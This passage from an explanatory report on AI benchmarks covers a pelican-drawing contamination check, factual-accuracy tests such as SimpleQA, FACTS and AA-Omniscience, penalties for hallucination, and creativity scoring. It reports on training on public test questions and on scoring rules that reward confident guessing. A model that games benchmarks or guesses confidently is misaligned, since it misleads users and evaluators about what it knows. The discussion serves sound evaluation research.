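These results make blatant training on the pelican by a single company unlikely, but they do not rule out a modest effect. The 95% intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each company drew the exact combination only three times. The experiment cost about $80, so many testers could afford a larger one.

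GPT-5.6 Luna was also the only judge of quality. Castillo did not check whether it would give the same ratings a second time, and did little to compare its ratings with human opinions. If it rates one company's style higher, the company term absorbs the difference, so being in the same family as one of the models tested matters less than it might seem. Random errors in its ratings are more serious, because they widen the intervals and make a real boost harder to detect. The wording also caused trouble, because some models read "plane" as a flat surface. A second model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings.

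The regression is also limited because it measures each boost relative to the average company. If all seven companies had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, the term for that combination would absorb the improvement and every boost would be zero. Only the simple ranking bears on this possibility, and 42nd place out of 48 suggests that any shared training had little effect. The ranking would be stronger evidence if we knew how hard a pelican on a bicycle was for models that had never seen the prompt.

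In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) praised the study and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific". Castillo thinks it more plausible that companies train on SVG drawings in general, which Google does openly. Such training would improve all 48 combinations together, so his experiment could not detect it. It would also make the pelican a fairer test, since a model that had learned to draw any animal on any vehicle would have the ability people hoped to measure.

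## Question sets that measure factual accuracy

Factual replies are easier to grade than the drawings in Castillo's pelican experiment because a tester can compare each reply with a reference answer instead of using a language model to judge each one. But somebody has to write thousands of questions that each have one right answer, and decide how to score questions the model leaves unanswered.

### Questions with one right answer

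SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that OpenAI gave the question writers. Each question had to have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" broke this rule because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be right, so the writer had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a television character's partner had to name the season, for example, but writers could not just add "as of 2023". Every answer needed a supporting web page and had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

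A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator agreed that the answer was unique and lasting, and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, OpenAI gave 1,000 of them to a third annotator. ChatGPT compared the answers and marked 56 of the annotator's as wrong, and the researchers then checked those 56 by hand. ChatGPT had misjudged 15 of them, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the page the annotator had cited. The other 28 revealed faulty questions. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition that had shown it in two different years. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions were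 faulty.

This method finds a mistake only when the third annotator disagrees with the first two. If all three relied on a web page with the wrong date, the question would pass, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The estimate also assumes that ChatGPT made no mistakes among the 944 answers it accepted. The true error rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than 3%. An error rate of this size hardly mattered in 2024, when the best model answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, but it makes small differences between models meaningless once they approach a perfect score.

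ChatGPT also graded the models' replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of these grades and disagreed with two.

### Keeping the questions that models got wrong

While writing a question, SimpleQA's annotators saw four replies to it from OpenAI's models, usually versions of GPT-4. They could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong.

An invented example shows how this lowers scores. Suppose half the questions in a pool are easy for a model and half are hard, and it answers each easy question correctly 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. The model should score 50% on the whole pool. If the writers keep only questions that it gets wrong at least once in four independent replies, they keep 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, of the easy questions and nearly all of the hard ones. The model should then score only 30% on the remaining questions. A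 second model that was equally good overall, but whose easy questions were unrelated to the first model's, would still score 50%. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so the second model's score would fall too, but probably by less.

Wei and colleagues looked for this effect by testing Anthropic's models, which had not been used to select the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so SimpleQA was hard for models from outside OpenAI too. But GPT-4o's lead might have been larger if the questions had not been selected to be hard for OpenAI's models.

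### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Google researchers later cleaned up OpenAI's test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists how many questions remained after each cleaning step and how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on them. The score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of attempted questions it gets right. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never declined to answer, so its score is nearly the same as its percentage of right answers.

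| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
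| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all the answers were dates. A model that was weak on dates or on Colombia would have seemed less knowledgeable than it was. In the largest cut after the first step, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions to respect publishers' wishes, not to improve quality.

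Correcting the reference answers raised Gemini's score by more than four points without any change to the model. Many of the corrections concerned numbers. When a model gave 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, it was marked incorrect under the old grading instructions because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new reference answer accepts anything within about 5%. For quantities in the hundreds or thousands, the margin is about 1%, and small counts must match exactly.

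The last step removed 73 questions to make the test harder again and leave developers room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, about what one would expect if it had answered 71 of the 73 correctly.

Haas and colleagues had also favoured difficult questions in earlier steps. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Average scores on the new test were almost the same as on the old one, but GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4, all statistically significant. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 2.9. Selecting questions this way should lower the scores of GPT-4o, which was used in the selection, and of the two Claude models, which are successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor of Gemini 2.0 Flash, dropped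 only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The mix of topics also changed, so selection may not explain all of the declines.

One remedy is to select questions with models that will not appear in the ranking. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a larger set of Google tests, one of which asks short questions about facts in Wikipedia. For that test, they kept only questions that five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, all got wrong. They ranked only closed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This avoids singling out any of the ranked models, but requiring all five models to fail makes the questions even less like those people ordinarily ask.

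### What a guess costs

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but under its instructions, "I don't know" might still score below an answer with invented facts.

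Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model can do neither unless it has seen the fact often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who want high scores on ordinary benchmarks have a reason not to do this. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

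The 2025 paper proposes subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so answering is better than declining when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the tester sets the penalty k to t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and 90% requires 9.

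The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, gives SimpleQA results for two of its models. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The table shows their scores under different penalties.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
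|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. However, neither model was told of any penalty, and either might have answered fewer questions if it had been.

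Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Otherwise the test rewards models that happen to be as cautious as the test's makers prefer. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They also want established benchmarks to adopt these rules, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence on developers who compete on all the other benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

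Penalties work as intended only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. If a model estimates an 80% chance of being right but is right half the time, it will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose a point per question on average. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on SimpleQA and found that it was consistently higher than their accuracy. Asking the same question 100 times gave a better indication. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

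SimpleQA's summary score discourages guessing much less than it seems to. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model gets right and the percentage of attempted questions it gets right. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, this F-score equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n). Wei and colleagues point out that a model can always raise it by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is much lower for most models. Guessing on one more question raises the expected score if the probability of being right is greater than c/(2c + 2i + n + 1), which is almost exactly half the model's current F-score. To maximize its expected score, a model with an F-score of 40% should therefore guess whenever it is more than about 20% sure, and a weaker model should guess when it is even less sure.

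The share of attempted questions that a model gets right has the opposite fault, because a model can reach 100% by answering only the question it is most sure of. In Cheng and colleagues' test of short questions, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the time. It ranked 14th of 15 models by plain accuracy but seventh by accuracy on attempted questions.

Another approach is to stop models from declining. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a better comparison of what the models know, although they include lucky guesses and no longer show which model will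 admit ignorance to an ordinary user.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy scoring, but not that developers train their models to guess. Scoring rules may encourage guessing, but Epoch AI's figures show that developers have a lot of freedom in how they respond. Anthropic and Google faced the same leaderboards, yet one released a model that declined most of the questions and the other released a model that declined almost none.

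### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, subtracts a full point for each error in its AA-Omniscience test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case from 2020.

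With p now standing for partly correct answers and a for abstentions, the score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. An answer counts as partly correct if it is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8.

Models with the same accuracy could get different scores. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the original questions right, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the remaining questions and GPT-5 to 81%. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions asked for Grok 4, for a score near zero, and 49 for GPT-5, for a score near −10. The best of the 36 models, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question.

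Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is a weakness and suggest that the penalty could be half a point instead. By the earlier formula, that would lower the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 33%. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong but does not give the size of the penalty. This leaves the confidence needed to answer unspecified, which is the problem that Kalai and colleagues wanted testers to avoid.

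According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version (1.1) still covers 42 topics but has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. The scoring formula is the same, but the company now calls the result the Net Score.

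Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a Net Score of 67. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% or so were abstentions or partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is 12/(12 + 9), or 57%. Because the published accuracy and Net Score are rounded, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

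The 57% rate describes only how the model behaves when it fails to give the right answer. It does not mean that more than half of the model's statements were false. About 13% of its answers were wrong (12 out of 91, counting the remaining 9% of questions as abstentions). A model can achieve a low rate without much knowledge by declining nearly everything it is unsure of. The lowest rates on the leaderboard, 4%, belong to two Gemini 4 models, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next with 8%. A model with 20% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 20% would make 16 errors per 100 questions, more than Claude Fable 5.2.

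The hallucination rate also causes a problem when Artificial Analysis combines it with other results. In the company's Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, these two parts contribute 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it answered one of the nine declined questions correctly, its hallucination rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, and the two parts would contribute 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points. Its total would fall slightly even though it gave one more right answer and no more wrong ones, a problem the Net Score does not have.

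### Checking a long answer claim by claim

People often ask for explanations or biographies rather than single facts, and these can contain dozens of claims. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models on 600 queries, asking for the same facts separately and as part of a more complex request. The models' answers were often inconsistent. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the long answer, and both right and wrong answers tended to come in runs.

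The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into claims and check each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, split biographies into short statements and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, had a language model search the web for evidence instead. Such methods can make mistakes when they split the text, make each claim understandable on its own, find evidence, or decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

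Suppose an answer about a bridge contains the sentence "Its architect also designed the older bridge upstream, which opened in 1894." Carelessly splitting this sentence into separate claims produces "The bridge opened in 1894", which is false of the bridge the answer is about. A search for evidence may find nothing about the older bridge, because few people have written about it. If the checker counts unsupported claims as false, the score will be too low for answers about obscure subjects. If the search finds two websites with different dates, the result depends on which one the checker relies on.

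A judge's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare, as when GenEval's software scores strong image generators. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and the judge catches 80% of these but also rejects 3% of the true ones. It will correctly reject 1.6% of all claims and wrongly reject 2.9%. The measured error rate will be 4.5%, more than twice the real one, and about two thirds of the rejected claims will be true.

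How the results are added up matters just as much. If the score is the share of supported claims, a model can improve it by including obvious statements. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%, and adding ten trivial true ones raises this to 90%. An answer that leaves out everything difficult may score 100%. The alternative, failing any answer that contains a false claim, penalises long answers, as GenEval 2 penalises long prompts. If a model had an independent 98% chance of being right on each claim, it would get all of 30 claims right only 55% of the time. The runs that ul Islam and colleagues found mean that errors are not independent, so a real model with the same error rate would probably write more faultless answers than this, and more answers with several errors.

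*HalluHard* (2026) goes further than FActScore and SAFE by testing conversations, in which a model may build on its own earlier mistakes. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and models must cite a source for their factual claims. A judge model then searches the web for each source and reads the full text, including PDFs. The citations make evidence easier to find, and reading the sources can show that a real source does not support the claim. But the test measures skill at citing as well as factual accuracy, because a true statement can have a bad citation.

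Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning also hallucinated in around 30% of cases with search. Both models date from late 2025, and the questions are hard by design. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's rates with and without search is more informative than either rate alone, because it suggests that search prevented about half of the hallucinations.

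### Memory, search, documents and images

A model can get a fact from its training, a web search, a document supplied by the user or a picture. The FACTS suite has a separate test for each source and averages the four scores. The short questions described earlier test memory. The search test has questions that need several steps, such as adding up the birth years of three boxers, and gives every model the same search engine. In the document test, the model must write a long answer using only the supplied text. In the image test, it must recognise what is in a picture and know facts about it. The table gives some results from December 2025, in percent.

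| Model | Average | Memory | Search | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

When answering from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.5 points below o3, but with a search engine it was only 1.6 points behind. Search can make up for missing knowledge if the model searches for the right things. On the test of answering from documents, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 26 points. That test penalises a model for adding anything the document does not support, even if it is true, so drawing on memory can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. The average score is therefore a poor guide for a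 company that wants a model to summarise contracts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on documents and images, second on memory and 13th out of 15 on search. The way Cheng and colleagues selected the search questions may explain part of its low rank on search. They removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and, in one of the four groups of questions, those that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably shares some of these models' strengths, so the selection may have removed questions it would have answered correctly.

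In the image test, an answer has to include the essential facts and contain no contradictions. One model described a mural of the alphabet and included all four essential facts, but failed because it said the artist's signature was white and inside the mural, when it was black and below it. Grok 4 covered the essential facts in 57.8% of its answers, almost as often as GPT-5 (59.9%), but only 32.0% of its answers were free of contradictions, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5.

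Some image questions also lack a single answer. One shows a locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The reference answer gives the year as 1949. A model replied that the design dated from 1939 and that this locomotive was built in 1945, and the judge marked both dates as contradictions. "Introduced" could refer to the design, the individual locomotive or its service with a particular railway, so this question would probably have broken SimpleQA's rules.

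The document test has the least reliable judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the document supports every claim in an answer, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate how many mistakes each judge made.

| Judge | Unsupported answers that it caught, out of 68 | Supported answers that it rejected, out of 252 |
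|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

GPT-5 agreed with people on 72% of the answers and Gemini on 76%. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed on 79% while catching no errors. On average, the two judges approved 78% of the supported answers and 42% of the unsupported ones. If these rates applied to every model, a perfect model would score about 78%, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to less than 4. The best score in the test was 74.2%, so the leading models may have had much less room for improvement than it appears. This calculation is rough because a judge's error rate can vary from model to model. The judges also reject answers that are too vague to be useful, which lowers some scores further.

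### Tests written by competitors

When SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite were introduced, the top-scoring model on each came from the company that introduced it: OpenAI's o1-preview on SimpleQA, and Google's models on the other two. For the FACTS memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each reference answer using search and later graded the replies. People checked the reference answers, but a question could enter the test only if Gemini had found support for its answer in Wikipedia.

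There is some evidence that this did not decide the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro already led GPT-5 by 4.6 points on OpenAI's SimpleQA, and led by only 3.3 on Google's version. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their single judge with a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, the ranking on the memory test stayed the same. OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions against its own models, which probably lowered their scores.

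A developer can also influence a comparison by choosing what to measure. OpenAI's blog post recommends looking at errors as well as accuracy, and in its example this makes the company's newer model look better than its older one. The recommendation is still sound, because the derivation of the penalty does not depend on who made it. The equal weights in the FACTS average are harder to justify. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5 overall, and a slightly higher weight for search would have reversed their order.

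Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do not sell competing language models, but their tests depend on companies that do. Epoch AI uses Google's questions and grading instructions. Artificial Analysis used GPT-5 to write the original AA-Omniscience questions and now uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade the answers. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions in GPT-5's style might favour OpenAI's models.

Models may also have been trained on the test questions, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct and SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the results of 86 models on the two groups and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions, its developer has probably trained on them. The FACTS tests also have public and private questions, so the same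 check can be used on other developers' models, but it would not work for Google's own models if their developers had access to both sets.

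## Creativity tests and automatic scoring

Stories have no reference answers, and human readers are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried psychological tests with fixed scoring rules, formulas that rate a text from its words, and judgements by other language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 checked these substitutes, and most found serious problems.

### Ten unrelated words

Jay Olson and colleagues published the Divergent Association Task in 2021. People taking the test name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the first seven valid nouns using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. If s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point the same way, about 0 if they are unrelated), the distance between the words is 100 × (1 − s). The test score is the average distance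 over all 21 pairs.

In a three-word example, suppose the similarity is 0.80 for "cat" and "dog", 0.10 for "cat" and "volcano", and 0.15 for "dog" and "volcano". The distances are 20, 90 and 85, so the score is their average, 65. If the person had written "treaty" instead of "dog", and its similarity to each of the other words was 0.05, the score would be 93.

An earlier study had found that GPT-4 outscored people on this test. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared a range of models with two baselines that they considered to have no creative ability. The first was a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no model family beat it at any temperature. For the second, they told the same models to choose words that would maximise the test score, and most families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions.

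If a program that draws random words from a dictionary beats every model, a high score can't be good evidence of creativity in a machine. The formula rewards originality and ignores whether the words suit any purpose. The other baseline, the same models with a different prompt, is less damaging to the test because it mainly shows that the prompt's wording affects the score.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore created a conditional version of the test, in which the ten nouns must differ from each other but still relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model's appropriateness score is the average similarity between its words and the cue, rescaled from 0 to 200. If this score is significantly higher than for random words, the model passes, and its creativity score is the average distance between its words, as before.

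Every model passed, so the final ranking depended on distance alone. The requirement is very easy to meet, because with 539 cues per model and 500 random lists, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough. Smaller models generally scored highest, which Nakajima and colleagues interpret as greater creativity, but they also followed the cue less closely. The paper's plots of distance against appropriateness are more informative than its ranking, because they show that no model was best at both.

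### Giving a human test to a model

The original test is still useful for people, whose scores on it correlate with their scores on older creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a common object. People can't draw words at random from a dictionary, so someone who thinks of "treaty" after "cat" has probably searched their memory widely. A program can get the same score without such a search. Evidence that a test is valid for people therefore isn't enough to validate it for models, and researchers have to do that separately.

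Some measures in human creativity tests are meaningless for chatbots. The Torrance tests, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, give credit for the number of ideas and the amount of detail. Listing thirty uses for a brick in a few minutes is impressive for a person, but any chatbot will list hundreds if asked. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) leaves out both measures for this reason.

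A 1994 test of imagination has the same difficulty with length. The psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent a creature from another planet and found that most of the creatures had legs, symmetrical bodies and other features of animals on Earth. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) gave this task to ten current models and 100 paid participants. Three models judged ten features of each creature, such as how it moves and reproduces, and gave a point for each feature that differed in kind from that of a typical animal on Earth. For example, a creature earns a point for rolling but not for having six legs. The table shows some of the average scores out of 10.

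| Who described the creature | Simple request | Request for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | 1.93 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 9.82 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.74 |

All ten models scored higher than the volunteers on the simple request, although GPT-6 Luna's average was within the volunteers' margin of error (1.57 to 2.31). A feature that the writer doesn't mention scores zero, so someone who describes only three features can't score above 3. The volunteers earned a fixed fee for a task advertised as taking five minutes, so they had little reason to write at length. The models' training data also included decades of science fiction, and probably Ward's paper. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge these problems and warn against concluding that models are more creative than people.

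Comparing the two requests is more useful. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest of the ten models on the simple request, but adding one phrase raised its score by more than six points. Ministral 3 14B scored highest on the simple request and second lowest when asked to be as different as possible. The simple request measured typical performance, meaning how strange a creature each model describes by default, and was a poor measure of how strange a creature it could describe. Models' scores also typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings of the same request.

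### Formulas that score a text

Other methods need no special task and can score any story. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gave the N tokens of the text probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10, as if each token had been picked from ten equally likely options. Some researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of surprise, but text full of typing errors would also have high perplexity.

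Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. One correction divides the number of different words by the number expected in a random text of the same length. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, this expected number is V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C). But the formula assumes all words are equally common. For a 500-word story and a vocabulary of 10,000, it gives 488 different words. Dividing by 488 instead of 500 hardly changes the ratio, so the correction cannot remove much of the effect of length in short stories.

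The Creativity Index scores a text by how much of it already exists on the web. For a minimum length L, it finds the share of words that fall outside any sequence of at least L words that also appears online, and then combines the shares for several values of L. If a ten-word sentence contains a run of six words that also appears online, the share is 40% for L = 5 and L = 6, and 100% from L = 7 upwards. The same sentence therefore scores 0.60 if the shares are averaged over L = 5 to 7, but 0.83 if they are averaged over L = 5 to 11.

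In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four measures on texts they had sorted into more and less creative groups. The table gives average scores for three of the measures, with the more creative group first. It leaves out the fourth, which measures repeated grammatical patterns.

| Texts compared | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
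| Film plots by people / by language models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Introductions of accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index distinguished the more creative film plots from the less creative ones, but it did not do so for the solutions or the papers. Perplexity barely differed in any of the three comparisons, and in two it was higher for the less creative texts. Common grammatical patterns appeared in 96.7% of the models' plots and 77.3% of the people's, but they were more frequent in unconventional solutions than in conventional ones. None of these formulas would detect a clever idea written in plain, familiar sentences.

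Even the Creativity Index's success with plots is uncertain. With one collection of web text, the gap between people and models was 0.18 at L = 5 but only 0.05 over lengths 5 to 11. Lu and colleagues also left out well-known films to avoid plots that were already online, which probably raised the human scores. And because all the less creative plots came from models, a formula could do well by detecting machine-written text without measuring creativity.

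### Two hundred stories

Tutone and colleagues compared formulas, a model judge and human readers on the same stories. They randomly chose 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from ideas that others post. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each from other ideas in the same collection. The 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each quality separately. Neither the volunteers nor the judge had information about who wrote each story.

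| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
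| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' ratings differed significantly only in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story a perfect score on six of them, including creativity. Its scores on those six therefore could not distinguish good AI stories from bad ones, or one model from another.

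Part of this ceiling may come from the instructions. Tutone and colleagues told the judge to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, whereas 5 meant "excellent" on the human scale. A story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The wording doesn't explain why human stories scored lower, though. The judge was favouring machine-written text in general. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories.

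Even for the human stories, where its scores did vary, the judge agreed poorly with the readers. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 0 means no relationship. The readers' creativity scores were related to their scores for novelty, surprise and value. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, so it seems to have rewarded detail.

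The formulas did worse. Most of their correlations with human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity, which could easily be chance with 200 stories. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Readers also tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories with high perplexity, the opposite of what we would expect if perplexity measured creative surprise.

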